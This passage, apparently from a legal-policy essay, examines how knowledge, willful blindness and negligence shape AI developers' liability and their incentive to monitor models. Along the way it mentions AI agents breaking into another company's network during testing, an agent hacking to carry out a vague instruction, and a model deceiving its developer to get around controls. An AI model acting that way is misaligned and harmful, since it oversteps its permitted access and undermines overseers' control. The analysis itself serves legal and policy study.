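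When a developer copies books to train a model, it can be liable even if it honestly believed that it had permission, but its knowledge affects how much it may have to pay. A copyright owner can choose statutory damages, which the court sets within a fixed range instead of measuring the owner's actual loss. The ordinary maximum is $30,000 per work, but it rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The *Cox* jury could award almost $100,000 per work only because it had found willfulness. Courts generally count reckless disregard of the owner's rights as willful, so proof of willful blindness is more than enough.

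Plaintiffs suing AI developers have often had direct evidence of knowledge, so they have not needed to prove willful blindness. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and that a cofounder knew the first of these collections was pirated. He ruled that training on books was fair use, a defense that makes copying lawful, but that fair use did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had kept as a permanent library. He planned a trial on damages, including whether the infringement was willful, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for roughly 500,000 works, or about $3,000 each. Damages for that many works could in theory have reached $15 billion without willfulness and $75 billion with it.

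In a parallel case against Meta, a document unsealed in January 2025 described one of the same libraries, LibGen, as a dataset that Meta knew to be pirated. The court still ruled that June that Meta's training was fair use, largely because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. If copying is fair use, no damages are due for it, so it doesn't matter whether the copying was willful. A developer that knew a book came from a pirate site may also argue that it did not infringe willfully because it believed in good faith that it was allowed to copy the book for training.

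Willful blindness would matter more to a developer that does not deal with the source directly. Suppose it buys millions of books from a contractor at a price so low that they are very likely pirated, and an executive tells the staff not to ask where the books came from. The developer would not actually know that the books were pirated, but a court could still treat its infringement as willful.

### When an AI agent breaks into a computer

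The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, typically requires that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. When an AI agent accesses the computer, a court has to decide whose access it was and whether that person or company intended it.

The Ninth Circuit addressed the first of these issues in August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued, and a trial judge barred the assistant from the site. The appeals court lifted the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", which made Amazon unlikely to win under the hacking law.

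This protects developers, but perhaps only when a user is in charge. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. In a passage reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the court stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) likewise describes the holding as limited to the facts presented. When an agent breaks into another company's network during its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, there is no outside user to whom a court could attribute the access. The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible, but the plaintiff or prosecutor still has to prove the developer's intent.

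A few days before the *Perplexity* ruling, the law firm Alston & Bird published *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), which describes three scenarios for this problem. In the simplest, a user tells an agent to hack a system. The paper treats the agent as a tool and the user as the intruder, which seems right. In June 2026 the White House told the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI agents, and cases where the user gave an explicit instruction would be the easiest to bring.

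In the next scenario, a company gives a capable agent a vague instruction, such as to find out a competitor's prices, and the agent carries it out by breaking in. Alston & Bird suggest that a court might ask whether the break-in was foreseeable, and that willful blindness could matter if the company had deliberately avoided learning how its agents get results. This is plausible for the parts of the law that require knowledge. But a foreseeable result is not necessarily an intended one, and foreseeability is normally a test for negligence. The case for willful blindness is stronger if the agent returns with data it could hardly have obtained lawfully and the manager sends it out again with orders not to log its methods. If the manager wants more of the same data and knows how the agent must be getting it, a jury might even infer intent, but it would do so from all the evidence rather than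 from the willful blindness alone.

In the last scenario, an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. Alston & Bird think criminal intent would be hard to prove here, though ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. Such evidence may well show recklessness, but recklessness is not enough under a statute that requires intentional access.

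Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI systems have no intentions, so laws that depend on intent could leave nobody responsible for what they do. They propose objective standards, which don't require proof of a guilty mind. A court could treat an AI system as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or could ask whether the people who built and used it took reasonable care. Their main reason is that a business should not be able to reduce its legal duties by replacing a human worker with a machine.

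If a human salesperson lied to customers about flood coverage, the insurer would usually be answerable for that fraud. An AI agent that misdescribes the coverage may have no intent to attribute to anyone, and the managers may not know what it is telling customers. Under an objective standard, customers could recover without proving what either the agent or the managers were thinking. The standard is attractive for civil claims, where the main issue is who should pay for the harm. It is a poor fit for criminal law, because a person could go to prison for a break-in they neither intended nor suspected. Courts also can't adopt it where a legislature has written "intentionally" into the statute.

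Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute that it was careless or that the harm was foreseeable, and a plaintiff whose claim requires intent still has to prove it. The law does not affect federal criminal law.

### Claims that do not depend on knowledge

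Plaintiffs can avoid most of these difficulties by suing for negligence. A customer whom the insurer's agent misled about floods would need to show that a reasonable insurer would have checked the transcripts, which is much easier than showing that a particular manager suspected the truth. Plaintiffs rarely have a company's internal messages when they sue, and a claim that depends on what managers believed may fail before the plaintiffs can obtain any. A negligence claim can also rest on mistakes by several employees, even if none of them understood the whole problem.

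The plaintiffs still have to show that the company owed a duty of care, which can depend on what it knew. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the Tumbler Ridge school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. According to McIntyre, Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the court accepts Stacey's comparison, the reviewers' alleged warnings will be central to the negligence claim as well.

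In a product liability suit, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design may win by showing that a safer design was feasible, whatever the developer believed, although courts first have to accept that a chatbot is a product. Claims for failure to warn require knowledge of the risk, but constructive knowledge, meaning what the developer should have known, is enough. In April 2026 a federal judge in California wrote that failure to warn depends on "knowledge, actual or constructive, of the risk", according to Courthouse News. The judge was deciding whether to pause a suit against OpenAI, over a ChatGPT user who killed his mother and himself, for a related case in state court, and was not deciding whether OpenAI was liable.

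State governments favor unfair competition and consumer protection laws because they often have to show only that a business practice was unfair or that a statement was likely to mislead. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state can bring a case over the safety claims without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew they were false, although the attorneys general also cite whistleblowers to show that the company should have known of the dangers.

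Public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights shared by the public, is less predictable. Negligence can be enough for some nuisance claims. But when California counties and cities sued paint companies for promoting lead paint, the appeals court in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) required proof that the companies had actually known of the hazard. A nuisance claim against an AI developer for promoting a dangerous product might face the same requirement, and proof of willful blindness could help meet it. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack asks for abatement, the usual remedy for a public nuisance.

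Even when a claim doesn't require proof of knowledge, proof that a company avoided learning the facts can strengthen it. OpenAI is defending a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University partly by arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Any company that makes this argument will have trouble if it turns out to have canceled a check that would have revealed the user's plans.

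Such proof can also increase what the company pays. California's grounds for punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, include despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. An executive who suspects that a product is hurting people and blocks the study that would confirm it may well meet that standard. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make a related allegation, that OpenAI treated deaths, if it considered them at all, as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand".

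To recover punitive damages, however, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and must tie the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent of the company. An engineer who deletes a worrying log does not expose the company to punitive damages unless someone at that level authorized or approved the deletion, or kept the engineer on knowing they were unfit.

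Civil penalties under state law can also depend on the company's state of mind. California judges consider willfulness when they set civil penalties for unfair competition. Arizona, one of the eight states that sued in October, allows civil penalties only for willful violations. But a violation counts as willful there if the company should have known that its conduct was unlawful, so Arizona doesn't need to prove willful blindness even to collect penalties.

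Proving willfulness can occasionally hurt a plaintiff. California law bars insurers from covering losses that the insured caused by a willful act, and generally from paying punitive damages. This hardly matters in a suit against a large developer, but someone suing a small deployer that could not pay a judgment itself may be better off proving carelessness instead.

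## How liability affects the choice to monitor

A company decides whether to monitor its AI systems long before anyone sues it. When a claim depends on what the company knew, monitoring creates evidence that a plaintiff could use, so a cautious lawyer might advise against it. The willful blindness doctrine reduces the benefit of staying ignorant, but only for a company that already strongly suspects a problem.

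### The moderator's dilemma

Early online services faced a similar choice. In April 1990 Rumorville, a newsletter available through the online service CompuServe, allegedly called a competitor a "new start-up scam". The competitor sued CompuServe for libel. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991, excerpted in *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*), a federal judge compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a publication was defamatory. CompuServe won because an outside firm uploaded the newsletter and CompuServe had no chance to review it first.

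Its rival Prodigy marketed itself as a family service. It used software to screen messages for offensive language, and its "board leaders" could delete messages. In October 1994 an unidentified user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on Prodigy's financial board, and the firm sued. Prodigy argued that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy's control over its boards made it a publisher, as liable for a libel as the person who wrote it. The judge dismissed the fear that other services would stop moderating, reasoning that customers might pay enough for a family service to cover the added liability.

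In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which shields online services from most claims over what their users post, and from claims over removing objectionable material in good faith. According to Project DISCO, a technology policy site, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the choice services would face without this protection "the moderator's dilemma". A service that moderates more may become liable because of what it learns, but moderating less leaves more harmful posts online.

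Prodigy lost because moderating put it in a legal category where liability didn't depend on whether it knew about the posts. For AI developers, however, knowledge can itself count against them. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, consider a developer whose staff find that a model makes false or dangerous statements and write new training data to correct it. The correction makes harm less likely, but it also shows that the company knew what the model could do. A developer that never checks what its model says leaves no such record. Henderson and colleagues want the law to avoid rewarding black boxes "deliberately designed to keep blinders on".

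They also see some legal incentives to monitor. Correcting the model can count as reasonable care in a negligence case, and a broader use of willful blindness would make ignorance less attractive. But they doubt that courts will find it enough that a developer knows, in general, that models say false things. Section 230 may not protect developers, because a model often composes new text instead of passing on someone else's.

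### What looking costs

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes the main result from *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992). Under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, the company gathers as much information about its risks as is worthwhile for society, because it pays for the harm its ignorance causes. Under negligence, how much it gathers depends on how courts define carelessness.

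Suppose a developer can monitor an AI agent for $1 million. Without monitoring, there is a 10 percent chance that the agent will cause $50 million of harm, or $5 million in expected harm. Monitoring cuts the chance to 4 percent and the expected harm to $2 million, so it prevents $3 million of expected harm at a cost of $1 million. Whether the developer monitors depends on the liability rule. In the table, q is the probability that a court would find an unmonitored developer willfully blind if the harm occurred.

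| Liability rule | Expected cost if the developer monitors | Expected cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3m | $5m |
| Actual knowledge only | $3m | $0 |
| Actual knowledge or willful blindness | $3m | $5m × q |
| The same, with a safe harbor for those who look and act | $1m | $5m × q |
| Negligence, if failing to monitor is careless | $1m | $5m |

Strict liability favors monitoring, but a rule that requires actual knowledge favors not monitoring if we assume that a developer that monitors will know about the remaining harm and fail to stop it in time. If courts also accept willful blindness in place of actual knowledge, monitoring saves the developer money only when 5q exceeds 3, which means q must exceed 0.6. Even if monitoring were free, q would have to exceed 0.4, because monitoring would still expose the developer to $2 million of expected liability that it could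 otherwise avoid.

q is probably far below 0.6 when the developer makes this decision. The two-part test requires a belief that a harmful fact is highly probable, and someone who sees a 10 percent chance of future harm does not have that belief. The probability rises after a serious warning. The doctrine therefore gives a developer more reason to keep a monitor on after an alarm than to install one in the first place.

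A safe harbor removes the $2 million of remaining liability if the developer monitors and acts on what it finds. Monitoring is then worth its cost when q exceeds 0.2. This threshold is much lower, but q may still be below it for a developer with no suspicions. A safe harbor encourages monitoring only if failing to monitor also carries some risk.

Negligence supplies that risk if courts treat the failure to monitor as careless. Even if they hold the developer liable only for the harm that monitoring would have prevented, not monitoring costs it $3 million, while monitoring costs $1 million. Courts can find a failure to monitor careless before monitoring becomes standard practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by operating without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio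 cost little compared with the cargo at stake.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* is less optimistic, arguing that developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions and the plaintiff can prove that those precautions would have prevented the injury. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo takes a middle position. He thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, but that negligence liability can still push them toward better testing, as it has in computer security. Some senators want to go further. At a September 2026 hearing, Josh Hawley summed up his preferred rule as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly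 and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

### What the example leaves out

Reputational losses usually make monitoring more attractive. If the harm would also cost the developer $20 million in lost business, regardless of what it knew, the threshold for q falls from 0.6 to 0.36. Legal costs make monitoring less attractive, because plaintiffs can demand monitoring records and the developer has to pay lawyers to review them. An extra $1 million in these costs would raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8.

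Liability also has less effect on a company that cannot pay. Under strict liability, a developer with less than about $16.7 million to lose would not buy the monitoring, because its expected savings would be under $1 million. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to monitor. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company may prefer to stay uninformed and insure against whatever the risk turns out to be.

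The example also assumes that victims always trace the harm to the developer. Suppose they trace it only 30 percent of the time without the developer's records, but always with them. Not monitoring then costs the developer $1.5 million and monitoring still costs $3 million, so even under strict liability the developer saves money by not monitoring. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, raised this type of problem for companies whose employees commit crimes. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter (*NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*), she said that strict corporate liability "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate".

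Raising penalties for everyone may not increase monitoring. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement show that harsh penalties on a professional firm can discourage monitoring inside it. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, propose high penalties with a reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. They would not reduce the penalty to zero, because a company that escapes all liability by being careful has too little reason to limit a dangerous activity. In the example, a full safe harbor would leave other people with $2 million of expected harm. A developer expecting a $2 million profit before the costs of monitoring and harm would launch the agent, even though those costs total $3 million.

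This is a good reason to prefer partial protection to the broader safe harbor that Henderson and colleagues suggest for developers that follow best practices. Their version offers certainty, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to start monitoring. Either version should protect only developers that act on the results. Otherwise a developer could collect alarming reports, ignore them and still claim the protection.

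### Rules that already require looking

US law requires banks to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury Department. The reporting duty generally covers transactions of $5,000 or more that a bank knows, suspects or "has reason to suspect" involve crime, so a bank cannot escape it by staying ignorant. Congress also protected banks from civil suits over these reports, but that protection does not excuse a bank that helps launder money.

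Banks can violate anti-money-laundering rules by failing to monitor transactions. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department said the bank did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume for more than six years. Prosecutors did not have to show that an executive suspected each criminal transfer and avoided confirming it.

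Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that a median of 4 percent of their reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so this figure probably understates the reports' value. But banks still have an incentive to report defensively, because they risk a fine for a missed report and almost nothing for a useless one. The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that higher fines can leave investigators with less usable information, because banks file so many trivial reports that the important ones become hard to identify.

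Under US export law, a seller who sees no warning signs generally has no duty to investigate what a customer says, but the Commerce Department tells sellers not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that reaches them in the normal course of business. The department's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer that awareness from willful avoidance of facts. Unlike the Model Penal Code's definition, it covers future events as well as existing facts.

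This matters for companies that rent out computers for training AI. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs by them. The reporting requirement relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department had not issued a final rule by the end of that year. Under guidance from May 2025, which instead lists warning signs, a provider may need a license if it knows a customer will train a model for certain Chinese military or weapons uses. A provider that ignores the warning signs risks liability, but it may avoid that risk by never collecting enough information to see them.

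Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to monitor their companies. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and must not consciously ignore that system. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court allowed a suit against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell to proceed after contaminated products killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety.

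Most suits against directors for not monitoring their company fail, because the plaintiff must prove bad faith. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), AmSouth Bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties over missing suspicious-activity reports, but its directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it failed. An AI company's board would be most exposed if it had never arranged to hear about safety incidents. Shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any recovery goes to the company, not to the people its products harmed.

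The US statute on child sexual abuse material takes the opposite approach to bank law. An online service must report apparent material to a national clearinghouse once it has actual knowledge of it, but the statute does not require the service to search for it. In 2023 Facebook submitted about 17.8 million reports and Apple submitted 267. Much of the gap reflects how much each company scans, though their products also differ.

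A duty to report risks without a duty to test for them can even discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can choose how much to learn about their products. The companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. A law that requires disclosure should therefore also require testing, unless some other liability already gives companies a strong reason to test.

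### What the AI statutes require

The newest AI laws combine the two duties to different degrees.

| Law | Duty to look | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Partial: large developers write and follow their own risk framework | Yes, usually within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Partial, through a similar framework | Yes, within 72 hours |
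| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Stronger: independent annual audits start in 2028 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes: developers must test models and track serious incidents | Yes, without undue delay |

California requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and then to follow it. They must therefore look for these risks, but they largely decide where to look and how thoroughly. The duty to report critical safety incidents is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would have to qualify in some other way, for example because a model had deceived its developer to get around controls. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer does not have to report an incident it never discovers.

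New York's law is similar, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A fine of that size would not persuade the developer in the example to spend $1 million on monitoring unless getting caught was certain. The law may have a larger effect through negligence suits, because a plaintiff could use a developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence of carelessness.

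The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor has less reason than the developer to avoid unwelcome findings, but it may not look very hard for them if it depends on the developer for its fees.

European Union law gives developers the clearest duty to know what their systems do. Kierans and colleagues explain that the AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must track, document and report serious incidents. The Act also requires monitoring of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, but an amendment has postponed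 those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

Congress has considered a federal version. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer could hardly supply such proof without testing its systems. Willful blindness would matter less under any of these laws, because a regulator could penalize a developer for not testing without having to prove what anyone there suspected.

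### Objections to a duty to look

Privacy is the most serious objection to monitoring that involves reading customers' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and stored transcripts can leak or end up in court. Compulsory monitoring also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. If the government compels a company to search private messages for crimes, a court may treat the company as a government agent and exclude the evidence it finds. This is one reason the statute on child-abuse material does not require companies to search for it.

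The objection is much weaker against testing a model before release or monitoring a company's own agents. OpenAI did not need to read any customer's messages to monitor the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. For customer conversations, a law could require automated checks that keep only flagged passages, though even these checks will sometimes expose innocent people.

A duty to monitor can also become little more than a duty to produce documents. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that regulation of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. An AI developer could do the same by running only the tests it expects its model to pass. Regulators can make this harder by choosing some of the tests themselves and by asking what the company changed after a bad result.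 But the more an inspection depends on the regulator's judgment, the less certain a developer can be that it has qualified for a safe harbor.

Fixed compliance costs are a greater burden for small companies. New York's law avoids much of this problem by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which seems reasonable for expensive tests of catastrophic risk. But the law leaves out small deployers that give powerful agents access to customers' accounts. These businesses may also have too little money for ordinary liability to influence them. Requiring them to keep basic logs and carry insurance would cost less than a full audit, but insurers would have to charge more when nobody read the logs to give the businesses a reason to read them.

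The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, usually cannot see what users do with it, so a duty to monitor every use would effectively ban open release. The developer can still test the model before release, including with its safeguards removed. After release, the businesses that run the model can monitor it better than the developer can. A developer might choose open release to avoid learning about misuse, much as Aimster used encryption, but developers also release weights to attract users and support research.
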